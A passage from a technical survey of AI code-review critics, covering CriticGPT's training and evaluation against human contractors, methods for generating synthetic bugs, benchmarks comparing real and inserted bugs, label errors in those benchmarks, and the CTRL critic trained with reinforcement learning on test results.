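The search then chooses among all 28, including the short ones from the early rounds. With r as the reward model's score, h as the number of highlighted passages and b as a bonus that the researchers set, it picks the critique with the highest value of

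$$r + b \cdot h$$

An additional comment therefore improves a critique's chances only if it lowers the reward by less than b. Suppose one critique has two highlights and a reward of 1.0, and another has four highlights and a reward of 0.4. With a bonus b of 0.2 per highlight, the shorter critique scores higher, 1.4 to 1.2. With a bonus of 0.5, the longer one scores higher, 2.4 to 2.0.

A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but contain more hallucinated bugs and nitpicks. The researchers tried four settings, which gave averages of two, three, four and five highlights, and used the one with four for most of their results. Changing the bonus doesn't require retraining, so an organisation that minds false alarms more than missed bugs can lower it.

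One critique that the researchers print in full combines a correct warning with a questionable one. The task was to open a file only if it was inside the folder `/safedir`, and ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT correctly warned that this is insecure. For example, a file in `/safedir_old` would pass the check. But CriticGPT also criticised the code for opening files only for reading, although the task hadn't asked for anything else, and suggested that this could create vulnerabilities. The researchers acknowledge that the critique exaggerates the other issues.

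Nobody knows which setting would be best for RLHF. To find out, OpenAI would have had to collect a separate set of ratings with each setting and train a model on each set, which McAleese and colleagues considered too expensive.

The search also depends on the contractors' work, because the reward model's scores determine which critiques are kept. When the researchers applied the same search to ChatGPT, its critiques became more complete but never as precise as CriticGPT's. Both the trained critic and reward model seem to have contributed to the result.

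### CriticGPT against the contractors

The researchers tested CriticGPT on two sets of faulty programs. The first contained inserted bugs that they had held out of training. The second contained natural bugs, in ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had scored poorly and described a clear fault in.

For comparison, contractors from the group that rates ChatGPT's answers wrote critiques of the same programs. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, and they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They declined 4% of tasks, which they were allowed to do. Other contractors, who never rated their own work, then compared the critiques. They did not know who or what had written each one, but they did see the description of the known bug.

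The results on natural bugs were as follows:

| Comparison | How often raters preferred the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| A person helped by CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A 69% interval is narrower than the usual 95% one. The 95% interval for the first row would run from about 58% to 67%, so raters clearly preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors'.

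On inserted bugs they preferred model critiques more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues convert preference rates into Elo ratings, the scale that ranks chess players. If two critics have ratings R_A and R_B, raters prefer critic A with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A rate of 80% corresponds to a lead of about 240 points, and 62.8% to a lead of about 90, so CriticGPT's advantage over people was much smaller on natural bugs. This was to be expected, partly because CriticGPT had trained mainly on inserted bugs and partly because people had already found the natural bugs in the test. The test therefore leaves out the natural bugs that raters overlooked, which are the ones they most need help with.

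The contractors' critiques fell short mostly because they contained fewer comments. The next most common reason was lack of knowledge, for instance of a Python library used in the task, followed by the difficulty of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely have beaten the models. The comparison was with typical contractors, whose ratings ChatGPT's training relies on. It dates from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since.

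ChatGPT also caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors did, without any training as a critic. Much of CriticGPT's advantage over people therefore came from the underlying model, so comparing CriticGPT with ChatGPT better measures what the rankings added.

### What the training added

To measure the improvement, the researchers trained critics from models of many sizes, up to that of GPT-4, and found that larger models missed fewer inserted bugs. If ChatGPT's results kept improving at the same rate, it would need about 30 times as much computing power in pre-training (the initial training on a large body of text) to match CriticGPT used without the search.

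The 30-fold figure is rough. It assumes that the trend continues well beyond the largest model tested, and McAleese and colleagues call it naive. It also comes from inserted bugs, the kind CriticGPT was trained on. Contractors chose many of these bugs because ChatGPT had missed them at least once, which could make ChatGPT look worse than it would on other bugs. They chose others to get past an early version of CriticGPT, so the selection didn't disadvantage only ChatGPT.

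Another comparison is more convincing because it used natural bugs. The public version of ChatGPT had received much more fine-tuning than CriticGPT, so the researchers trained a second version of ChatGPT on part of its data, with about as much training as CriticGPT. CriticGPT without the search found more of the natural bugs than this version and raised fewer false alarms. Rankings of critiques were more useful for training a critic than a similar amount of training on general human preferences.

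Training a model to write critiques also had an advantage over training one to give verdicts. McAleese and colleagues tested whether the gap that Saunders and colleagues had found between judging and explaining also appears in code. They took the 10% of cases in which their largest discriminator was most confidently wrong about whether someone had tampered with the code. Critics still caught the inserted bug in about 54% of these. The discriminator's verdicts were clearly not a good guide to what the critics could find, but the two kinds of model had different training data, so this doesn't settle which skill is easier for a model.

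### People working with the critic

In the human–model team experiments, contractors started with CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. They often left its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own.

Teams of a person and CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people working alone. Their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's but contained fewer hallucinated bugs. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people 60.4% of the time, no better than the 62.8% for CriticGPT alone. For these short programs, the person contributed mainly by removing false claims. That is still valuable, because CriticGPT hallucinated bugs and raised nitpicks much more often than people did. OpenAI reports that raters sometimes made mistakes after reading a hallucinated bug.

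CriticGPT also helped find errors that raters had overlooked. The researchers had it critique a large number of ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code, and CriticGPT ran without the search. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

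The 6% applies to "flawless" answers generally and the 24% only to those that CriticGPT flagged, so the two aren't directly comparable. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of the answers, reviewers would have confirmed problems in 24% of that quarter, or 6% of the whole, the same share that second raters found on their own. The critic would still have been useful, since people could have found as many problems by rereading only a quarter of the answers. Reviewers may also have accepted some critiques because they sounded convincing, which would inflate the 24%.

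The researchers narrowed the search further by starting with the answers whose critiques the reward model had scored highest. Reviewers then found more real problems and fewer hallucinated ones.

### Training without inserted bugs

Inserting bugs took a lot of human work, so it matters whether training the critic required it. McAleese and colleagues trained other critics using only rankings of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both natural and inserted bugs. GPT-4 judged this comparison, using questions like those on the contractors' form, and the researchers didn't repeat it with human judges.

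McAleese and colleagues suspect that the rankings of critiques of unmodified code were too inconsistent to learn from. They had pairs of raters judge the same critiques. Raters agreed well on whether a critique had found a known bug, but much less on whether it was complete, contained a nitpick or contained a hallucinated bug. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code was ordinary, low-rated ChatGPT code with no known bug to refer to. They agreed much more when the code had an inserted bug and they had a description of it.

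Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose that one of two critiques really is better and that each rater independently picks it with probability a. Two raters then make the same choice with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

If two raters are each right 90% of the time, they agree in 82% of cases. If each is right 65% of the time, they agree in about 55%, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. A reward model trained on rankings from the less accurate raters gets a wrong label for about one pair in three. It might then learn to reward other things that influence raters, such as a confident tone, and PPO would train the critic to produce more of them.

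The explanation is plausible, but leaving out the inserted bugs changed other things too. Many unmodified answers contain no serious bug, so ranking their critiques mostly means ranking minor remarks. If the researchers trained these critics on the roughly 5,700 unmodified tasks in the dataset, they also used fewer than half as many tasks as for the full CriticGPT. A fairer test would have trained both kinds of critic on the same number of tasks and had people judge the results.

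The experiment supports giving raters a known bug, but it doesn't show that a person has to insert it. Earlier raters had already described the natural bugs in the test set, so the people comparing critiques knew what to look for. The natural bugs were easier for people to find and less severe than inserted ones, which could make them less useful for training. McAleese and colleagues suggest that models could learn to insert bugs instead, though they didn't try it.

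### Where CriticGPT fell short

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of Python, usually with the bug in one place. It couldn't open other files in a project, and the researchers didn't study bugs whose causes are spread over many lines. In describing OpenAI's later code reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

The bugs that contractors inserted also differed from ChatGPT's own mistakes, and this affected what CriticGPT learned to report. Without the search, it did relatively better on inserted bugs than on natural ones. The researchers also found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs but still occur in real code.

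Critiques didn't significantly help people judge code on hard programming-contest problems. McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and gave them 20 minutes to decide which was which without running either. An early critic had written one critique of each solution. People were less accurate on harder problems. The researchers suspect the critiques didn't help because the critic had too little computing power relative to the model that wrote the programs. They had generated a great many solutions to find any that passed, whereas the critic had one attempt at each and couldn't spot the remaining bugs. The result may not hold for newer critics, because this one did not use the search and today's models are far better at contest problems.

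This experiment is nevertheless closer to the purpose of the project than most of the others, because it measured whether people reached the right verdict. Elsewhere, McAleese and colleagues assume that if raters catch more bugs, their ratings will train a better coding model. Because of the cost, they didn't test this by training one model with CriticGPT's help and another without it. The assumption could fail if the critic consistently misses certain kinds of bugs. Different raters make different mistakes, and some of these cancel out over many ratings. But if all the raters read critiques from one model, they may all make the same mistake, and RLHF would then teach it to the coding model.

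### The comparison that is missing

The researchers compared CriticGPT with people, two versions of ChatGPT and critics trained on unmodified code, but every critic they trained used rankings from human contractors. The study is good evidence that human rankings can train a useful critic, but it doesn't show that the rankings have to come from people.

A model might well have been able to judge whether a critique caught the inserted bug. Once someone has written down what the bug is, a judge only has to check whether the critique mentions it, which is easier than finding the bug. The human raters also agreed most on this question. McAleese and colleagues had already set up GPT-4 to answer the questions on the contractors' form, and they trusted it enough to judge the critics trained without inserted bugs.

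The contractors' other judgements would have been harder to delegate to GPT-4. A judge can recognise a hallucinated bug only by knowing that the code is right where the critique says it is wrong, and the description of the inserted bug doesn't help with that. The critic was also built on GPT-4, so GPT-4 might have believed the critic's false claims. A direct test would have been to have GPT-4 rank the same 45,000 model critiques, train a second critic on those rankings, and ask people to compare the two critics on natural bugs.

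## Bugs made by models, in training and in testing

The contractors who inserted bugs into code for CriticGPT had to understand each program well enough to break it subtly, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that models could learn to insert the bugs instead. Since then, researchers have used three main methods to make bugs without paying people to insert them. All three still need working code and tests, which people mostly wrote for other purposes.

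### Three ways to make a bug

The simplest way to create a bug is to make a small change, or mutation, to a working program. *SynthFix* (2026), a paper on automatic repair, describes doing this with MBPP's short Python problems by swapping operators, shifting limits by one or altering conditions. The researchers kept a changed program only if the original passed the problem's tests and the changed version failed at least one.

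In the summing function, changing `[:3]` to `[:2]` gives the wrong sum for almost any list, so any reasonable test catches it. But the subtler change from `x > 0` to `x >= 0` passes every test if none includes a zero, and the method then discards the program even though it has a bug.

In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) wanted bugs that arise as side effects of other work, as programmers' bugs often do. They gave a coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, a copy of one of 128 existing software projects. The agent had to think of a new feature and add it without breaking anything. The researchers ran the project's own tests. If at least one failed, they kept the result as a bug, and a model wrote a bug report from the test output. If none failed, the agent had to keep changing the code until one did. These count as natural bugs, although those made after the tests first passed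 are a little less accidental than a programmer's.

The third way uses old bug fixes. Reversing a fix turns working code back into faulty code. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with more than 134,000 fixes from public Python projects. They filtered these, inspected the selected ones by hand, and reversed the remaining 13,407, which came from 688 projects. They then fine-tuned a model with 9 billion parameters to read a correct file and write the change that restores the old bug. Given a file it has never seen, the model writes a new bug of a similar kind. The researchers kept the new bug only if it made a previously passing test fail.

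In a second version, SWE-at-Scale+, the trained model describes the change in words and another model edits the code. The editing model receives ordinary instructions, with no indication that the result will be a bug.

| Method | Starting material | Check | Human work it reuses | Record of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small mutations | Short working programs | The changed program fails a test that the original passes | Solutions and tests | The exact edit |
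| Added features | Whole projects | At least one existing test fails | Projects and their tests | The failing tests and a large change that contains the fault |
| Reversed fixes | Old fixes for training, then any working file | At least one test that used to pass now fails | Fixes, projects and their tests | The exact edit |

The last column matters for training critics. CriticGPT's contractors could judge critiques reliably because they knew what the bug was. After a mutation or a reversed fix, the edit identifies the bug. A bug introduced while adding a feature is harder to locate, because the average added feature in BugPilot changed about four files and added more than 400 lines. The failing test shows that something in those lines is wrong, but someone still has to work out what before they can check a critique against it.

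The tests also limit what these methods can produce, because a bug that no test detects never enters the dataset. The contractor's `[[]] * n` bug could easily be excluded this way. A team that already runs its tests needs a critic mainly for the bugs its tests miss, and the check removes those bugs from the dataset. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem for projects with weak tests.

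### How closely the bugs resemble real ones

Sonwane and colleagues had a language model sort bugs into types. The bugs from added features were spread across the types much as real bugs were. SWE-smith, an earlier collection made largely by editing or rewriting single functions, had a larger share of logic errors than real bugs did. When the researchers told an agent to insert bugs deliberately, most of these bugs involved outdated records or data that two parts of a program shared by mistake. This may be partly because the instructions suggested several bugs of this kind.

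The added features were much larger than real patches, averaging 4,376 tokens compared with 394 for the patches in SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 real issues. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that each bug made this way took about 2.3 million tokens, compared with about 17,000 for each of their own. Sonwane and colleagues point out a further difficulty, which is that better coding agents will break fewer things by accident.

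To test how realistic reversed fixes are, Chen, Zhang and colleagues showed three software engineers a generated bug and a real one from the same project, and asked which they would be more likely to meet at work. The engineers chose the generated bug in 55.9% of cases, and in 61.2% for SWE-at-Scale+. A perfect imitation would be chosen about 50% of the time, so these figures show that the generated bugs look plausible but don't establish that they match real ones. The generated bugs were much harder to repair. An agent using DeepSeek V4 Flash resolved 91.8% of the real issues but only 48.5% of the generated ones, or 33.2% for SWE-at-Scale+. Part of that gap may arise because the real issues had been public for years, so their solutions could have been in the models' training data.

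Training on real fixes produced more variety. When the researchers generated 200 candidates for each of 50 files this way, 88% of the usable bugs were distinct, compared with 62% when they only prompted DeepSeek V4 Flash to insert bugs.

### What models learn from made-up bugs

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) shows that a detector trained on made-up bugs can do much worse on real ones. The researchers fine-tuned CuBERT, a small model for code, to detect places where a programmer had used the wrong variable. Half of the training data was correct code, and half was code with randomly inserted bugs. The detector was almost perfect on a test of the same kind. When the researchers replaced the test bugs with real ones from GitHub, precision (the share of reported bugs that are real) fell by 7% and recall (the share of bugs that the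 detector finds) fell by 56%.

They next added a large amount of correct code, because correct code can outnumber code with such bugs by about 2,000 to 1. Precision fell to 3%, so 97% of alarms were false. The bugs used in training had been the wrong kind and far too common.

The remedy was to train in two stages. For wrong variables, the first stage used about 147,000 inserted bugs and as many correct functions. The second used only 626 real bugs, among about 119,000 correct functions. He et al. found that leaving out either stage, or mixing the two, gave worse detectors. Their models were tiny by today's standards, but the result suggests using inserted bugs for most of the training and then a few hundred real ones to correct the detector.

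BugPilot tested which synthetic bugs are most useful for training. The abstract reports that training on 1.2k bugs gave results 2% better than training on 3k from other datasets. (The introduction gives 2.3k instead of 3k, counting records of successful repairs.) A comparison with equal amounts of data is easier to interpret. Sonwane and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model, on about 5,600 records of Claude Sonnet 4 repairing bugs. They then continued training on about 1,200 more records from a single source. The table shows how many SWE-bench Verified issues each model resolved, averaged over three runs.

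| Source of the additional bugs | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Agent told to insert bugs | 49.9% |
| SWE-smith | 50.5% |
| Real code changes, undone | 50.7% |
| Features that broke something | 51.9% |

The accidental bugs did best, but they beat undone code changes by only 1.2 points, or six issues out of 500. The advantage didn't appear with a 14-billion-parameter model, where the same additional training lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%.

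The experiment also trained agents to repair code rather than critique it. The agents imitated a stronger model's successful repairs, whereas a critic has to notice a fault without a bug report and explain it. Bugs that help train repair agents may also help train critics, but BugPilot provides only indirect evidence for this.

Eslamloo and Roy (2026), in *RXSynth*, tested the detection of bugs that crash Java methods with certain common errors. They first found that real examples are scarce. Four public collections contained 3,202 bugs, but only 170 pairs of faulty and repaired methods met their criteria. They based 4,275 synthetic pairs on these. In a sample of 500 synthetic pairs, running the code confirmed that 84.2% contained the intended bug and a repair that removed it.

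They then trained detectors to tell whether a single method was the faulty or the repaired version. On real bugs, the detectors had a ROC-AUC between about 0.55 and 0.64, whether they had trained on real or synthetic examples. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random faulty method as more suspicious than a random repaired one, so guessing gives 0.5. More synthetic data wasn't enough, perhaps because a single method often lacks the information needed to tell, such as whether its callers can pass in an empty value.

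One detector reached 0.83 when the researchers trained it on synthetic bugs derived from the same real bugs in the test. A real bug and the synthetic bugs derived from it should stay on the same side of the split between training and test data, or the test will partly measure memorization.

The repaired version in these pairs was also usually the longer one. When detectors could see both versions, a rule that called the longer one repaired was right 84.7% of the time. Two trained models scored 70.4% and 74.8%. In the 36 pairs where the repair didn't add length, both fell to about chance, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed above 94%. Programmers often fix a crash by adding a check, so a small model can learn that code with more checks is better. Reversed fixes probably carry the same clue. A critic trained on them could start to report missing checks that a program doesn't need, which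 would be hallucinated bugs.

### Synthetic code with human labels

Cohen, Ohayon and colleagues (2025), in *Code Review Without Borders*, compared real and synthetic training data for the simpler job of predicting whether a change needs a person to review it. They wanted a model that could do this for a programming language with no labeled examples, so they had GPT-4o translate Java changes into C++ and gave each translation the label of the original. They trained one copy of CodeBERT, a small model for code, on the translations and another on real C++ changes, then tested both on real C++.

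| Measure | Trained on real changes | Trained on translations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Precision | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

F1 combines precision P and recall R in one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A critic with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.2 has an F1 of 0.32, well below their average of 0.5.

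According to the paper's text, the real data gave better results on every measure, but its table shows the synthetic data level or slightly ahead. The differences are small and the paper gives no margins of error, so the two kinds of data are best treated as equal. Both models are also weak, since each is wrong about a third of the time. The labels came from records of human review, so the experiment replaced the code in the training data but kept the human judgement.

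### Whether made-up bugs test a critic fairly

A critic's developers also need bugs to test it on. Made-up bugs are convenient because the right answer is already known, but they may be too easy. Two papers from 2026 compared made-up and real bugs and found gaps of very different sizes.

Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested 12 models on reviewing code that describes computer hardware. Each of 42 designs had a correct version, a version with a real bug that a code-writing model had produced while attempting the design, and a version with a mutation such as a swapped operator. Each model saw the specification and one version, and had to say whether the code was correct.

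With 12 reviewers and 42 designs, there were 504 chances to miss a bug of each kind. The reviewers missed 28 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 mutations (1.8%). One weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, accounts for 9 of the missed real bugs and 4 of the missed mutations. The difference doesn't depend on that model, because the other 11 reviewers missed 19 real bugs and 5 mutations in 462 chances for each kind. Mahmud suggests that a mutation stands out because it changes one visible symbol, whereas a code-writing model's mistake is in code that the model wrote to look right.

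Mutations gave no new information about false alarms because the correct versions were the same in both comparisons. Reviewers rejected about a fifth of them each time. Across the full benchmark of 114 designs, reviewers rejected correct code 325 times and missed bugs only 59 times. The false rejection rate ranged from 2% to 59% across models. Asking GPT-4.1 for its reason before its verdict cut its rate from 59% to 19%, but the model then missed more bugs.

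Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, reported a far larger gap. They tested five models on 100 changes with inserted bugs and 50 real pull requests from well-known projects. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 of 0.847 on the inserted bugs and 0.066 on the real pull requests.

| | Mahmud | Kumar, Bararia and Raj |
|---|---|---|
| What differs between the two sets | The bug | The bug, the project, the size of the change and the source of the labels |
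| Size of the code | The same 42 designs | A median of 5 lines for inserted bugs and 117 for real ones |
| Labels for real bugs | A simulator ran the code | A script extracted them from the fixes |
| The reviewer's task | Say whether the code is correct | List the faults and where they are |
| Result | Caught 98.2% of mutations and 94.4% of real bugs | F1 of 0.847 and 0.066 |

Some of the difference comes from the task. In Mahmud's main test, a reviewer gets credit for calling faulty code faulty, even if its reason is wrong. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained only 41%. F1 is stricter in this respect, because a reviewer has to find the right fault and loses credit for each false alarm.

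Size probably matters too. Kumar, Bararia and Raj found that Haiku did much worse on long changes than on short ones. But the changes with inserted bugs were all 40 lines or shorter and most of the real ones were longer, so the data can't show how much of the drop comes from length and how much from the bugs.

The labels are a more serious problem. For the real pull requests, a script labeled each place that a fix had changed as the location of a bug. Nobody checked the results, and the researchers acknowledge that some of these changes may have been tidying. A reviewer that ignored the tidying would still lose credit. The researchers also don't say whether they reversed the fixes before showing the code to the models. If they didn't, the models were looking for bugs that had already been fixed.

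Another result in the same paper suggests that 0.066 is much too low. Haiku scored 0.364 on the Martian Code Review Benchmark, which has 50 other real pull requests and 136 comments that people selected. That is still far below 0.847, so short mutations do flatter a reviewer. Mahmud's gap is the better estimate of what the kind of bug contributes on its own, at least for small hardware designs. (The paper by Kumar, Bararia and Raj came out of a project at VibeOps, a company that sells automated code review.)

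### Tests built on bugs that people confirmed

Software projects keep records of many real bugs, along with evidence that somebody thought them worth fixing. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, used these records to build CRBugBench, a set of 1,000 reviewing tasks from 98 public projects. For half the bugs, a human reviewer pointed out the problem in a pull request and the programmer dealt with it before merging. The other half got through review and were reported later. The researchers traced each of these to the pull request that introduced it by checking who last changed the faulty lines.

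Tracing bugs this way is unreliable because the last person to touch a line may only have reformatted it. The researchers used language models to filter out these cases, along with comments that weren't about bugs. They then checked 40 of the remaining tasks themselves and judged 37 to be valid.

Reviewing agents received the whole project as it stood at the time, without being told that it contained a bug, and listed their findings in order of severity. Three models then judged by majority vote whether any finding matched the known bug. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, included the known bug in its first five findings for 79.6% of the bugs found before merging and 64.2% of those found afterwards. It averaged 71.9%, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model about five months older.

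The bugs found after merging fill a gap in CriticGPT's evaluation, which used only natural bugs that raters had already noticed. These are bugs that the original reviewers missed, and the agent still caught almost two-thirds of them. People had caught all of the first half and none of the second, so a person and the agent together would have caught

$$0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 64.2\% = 82.1\%$$

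of the bugs. The 50% for people alone comes from how the researchers built the benchmark and isn't a measure of how good human reviewers are.

CRBugBench measures only recall. An agent can fill its other four places with false alarms without lowering its score, so a high score doesn't show that developers would want to read its reviews. The projects are also public, so a model may have seen the later fix during training. Yang and colleagues therefore built 800 more tasks from two private codebases at a large company, where performance fell by up to 25.5%.

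Another possible reason for that fall, besides unfamiliar code, is that a reviewer could see 46.1% of the bugs from the changed lines alone in the public projects, but only 22.8% in the private ones. The researchers estimate that this difference accounts for about a fifth of the gap. Such visibility also points to a weakness of mutations as test material, since the altered symbol is always in the changed lines.

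### When the labels are wrong

Tests of critics usually rely on running code to decide which programs are faulty, which can label correct programs as faulty and faulty ones as correct. Mahmud's benchmark originally had 120 designs. In six of them, the "faulty" version did what the specification asked and failed only because of quirks in the simulation, such as an artificial delay. Reviewers appeared to miss 118 bugs across the benchmark, and removing these six designs reduced that number to 59.

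Errors in the other direction make critics look too suspicious. Farrag audited Jin and Chen's benchmark and found problems besides the unrun tests described earlier. Independent tests or counterexamples contradicted the labels of 3.3% of the benchmark's 1,027 distinct programs, and another 27.2% didn't compile. Most of the programs that didn't compile had indentation errors, which the instructions told reviewers to ignore. In 28 cases, correcting the indentation gave an apparently correct program, so a reviewer that followed the instructions and accepted it would have been marked wrong.

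The 533 pairs of MBPP programs came from only 91 tasks, so each task's supposedly correct solution appeared about six times. Eight of these solutions were defective, and together they appeared 46 times.

When reviewers had to explain their verdicts and propose fixes, they rejected 20.3% of the "correct" programs under the original labels and scoring. The figure was 16.0% after the audit, and the 5.9% given earlier after Farrag checked disputed programs against their written requirements. Changes to the labels don't explain the whole drop, because the audited figure also includes Java programs and uses a slightly different calculation. The 5.9% may be a little low, since Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that reviewers had rejected. The rate is 8.7% if programs whose only defects appear with extremely large or small numbers count as correct.

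Even so, most of the apparent false alarms were justified. After the audit, 406 rejections of "correct" programs came with a fix that Farrag could extract, and 285 of these were rejections of programs that later turned out to be defective. Farrag also checked every "correct" program that a reviewer had rejected and confirmed defects in 39 more. In 29 of them, a reviewer had already named the defect. A critic trained to agree with the original labels would have learned not to report those bugs.

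## Test results as the teacher: critics trained without human critiques

Tests can show whether a critique was useful, as well as whether a program is correct, because a program revised in response to the critique either passes or fails. Xie and colleagues used this signal to train a critic without critiques from humans or a stronger model, through a method they call CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning). The critic began as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and an unchanged copy of the same model wrote and revised the programs.

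### Writing critiques with the test results in view

Qwen2.5-Coder is a poor critic of its own programs. On CodeContests, a set of hard programming-contest problems, 7.88% of its programs passed at the first attempt, and 8.36% passed after it had critiqued and revised them. Revising from the raw test output was only slightly better, at 8.97%. But when the model first wrote a critique based on the test output and then revised, 11.76% passed. The output shows an input on which the program fails, and the model can often work backwards from that failure to the cause.

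People often want a critic precisely because they have no tests to run, so Xie and colleagues used the test results only to produce training examples:

1. The model wrote one program for each training problem, and a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) tested it.
2. A template turned the result into a hint. If the program failed some tests, the hint gave an input, the expected output and the actual output. If it crashed, the hint gave the error. If it failed every test, the hint recommended asking for a fresh start, and if it passed them all, brief praise.
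3. The model read the problem, the program and the hint, and wrote a critique with an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. The instructions told it not to give the solution or mention the hint, and the researchers discarded critiques that mentioned the hint anyway.
4. They fine-tuned the model to write the same critiques from the problem and the program alone.

For the summing function, the hint might show that the input [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5] should give 6 but gave 3, which makes it easy to see that the function counted the zero. After fine-tuning, the critic has to identify this error from the code alone. That is a reasonable expectation because the code contains the error, whereas many of the public review comments discussed earlier depended on files or conversations that weren't in the critic's input.

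### Rewarding critiques that lead to working programs

Fine-tuning teaches a critic to imitate the examples, and the paper describes no check that the examples led to working programs. The reinforcement learning stage adds that check. Let z stand for a problem together with a program that attempts it. The critic Q_θ writes a critique c, the unchanged copy π writes a revised program y, and R(y) is 1 if y passes every test and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the critic to increase

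$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\;\mathbb{E}_{c \sim Q_\theta(\cdot \mid z)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid z,\, c)}\,[R(y)]$$

which is the average chance that a revised program passes.

This reward is noisy. A good critique can earn nothing because the reviser makes a new mistake, and a useless one can come before a lucky fix. Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, the method behind CriticGPT, which in their version trained an additional network to predict how much reward to expect. The predictions were unstable, so they switched to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no such network. GRPO samples several critiques of the same program and compares the reward of each, R_i, with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

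$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A_i is the advantage. Training makes critiques with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the critic writes four critiques of the summing function and only one leads to a working program. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The successful critique gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Rarer successes get larger advantages. In the actual groups of eight critiques, a single success gets 2.65. If all the critiques in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that program.

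The reward applies to the whole critique, including any false claims in it. In one example from the paper, the task was to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program added the counts for the two conditions, so it double-counted substrings that met both. The trained critic mentioned this overlap but also falsely claimed that the program failed to consider every substring. It then recommended checking each substring with nested loops. A program that follows this advice gives the right answers, so if it runs fast enough, the critique receives the full reward despite the false claim.

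The reward also doesn't enforce the instruction not to give the solution. A critique that contained a complete working program would probably receive a reward of 1. The danger is smaller here than it was with Claude Opus 4.6, whose code the weaker agents copied, because CTRL's critic and reviser started as the same model, so the critic had no better coding ability to pass on.

### What each stage of training added

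The table shows how Qwen2.5-Coder's programs for CodeContests performed with different kinds of feedback. The last two columns are shares of all tasks, so their difference is the gain over 7.88%.

| Feedback before revision | pass@1 | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Untrained critic that sees the test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
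| Critic after fine-tuning only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| The same critic, two rounds | 14.18% | 7.27% | 0.97% |
| The same critic, three rounds | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% |

Fine-tuning clearly improved the format of the critiques and the critic's ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and for wrong programs, rose from 61.2 to 68.6. But pass@1 stayed at 8.36%. The fine-tuned critic helped fix more wrong programs than the untrained one, but it also led the reviser to break almost four in ten of the correct ones.

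Reinforcement learning had nearly the opposite effect. Macro F1 barely changed, reaching 69.1, but the share of correct programs that the reviser broke fell to about one in nine. The final critic, given only the code, did as well as the untrained model had done when it was also given the test results.

The critic could also help a stronger model. GPT-4o solved 20.61% of the CodeContests problems by itself, 20.97% after one round of its own critiques, and 23.03% after one round of critiques from the CTRL critic. But on LiveCodeBench, which has more recent contest problems, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic (35.36%) than with the trained one (33.39%). Averaged over three benchmarks, the trained critic's lead over the untrained one was less than one percentage point. The 106.1% improvement in the paper's abstract is a relative figure for Qwen2.5-Coder on CodeContests, where five rounds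 of critiques raised pass@1 from 7.88% to 16.24%.

### What repeated revision can achieve

Xie and colleagues' simulated strong critic, described earlier, keeps 90% of correct programs correct and gets 30% of wrong ones fixed. If those rates hold in every round and p_t is the share of correct programs after t rounds, then

$$p_{t+1} = 0.9\,p_t + 0.3\,(1 - p_t) = 0.3 + 0.6\,p_t$$

Starting from 10%, the share rises to 36% after one round, 51.6% after two and 61% after three. It levels off at 75%, where the programs that revision breaks in each round exactly balance those it fixes. In general, if a is the chance that a correct program stays correct and b the chance that a wrong one gets fixed, the limit is

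$$p^* = \frac{b}{b + (1 - a)}$$

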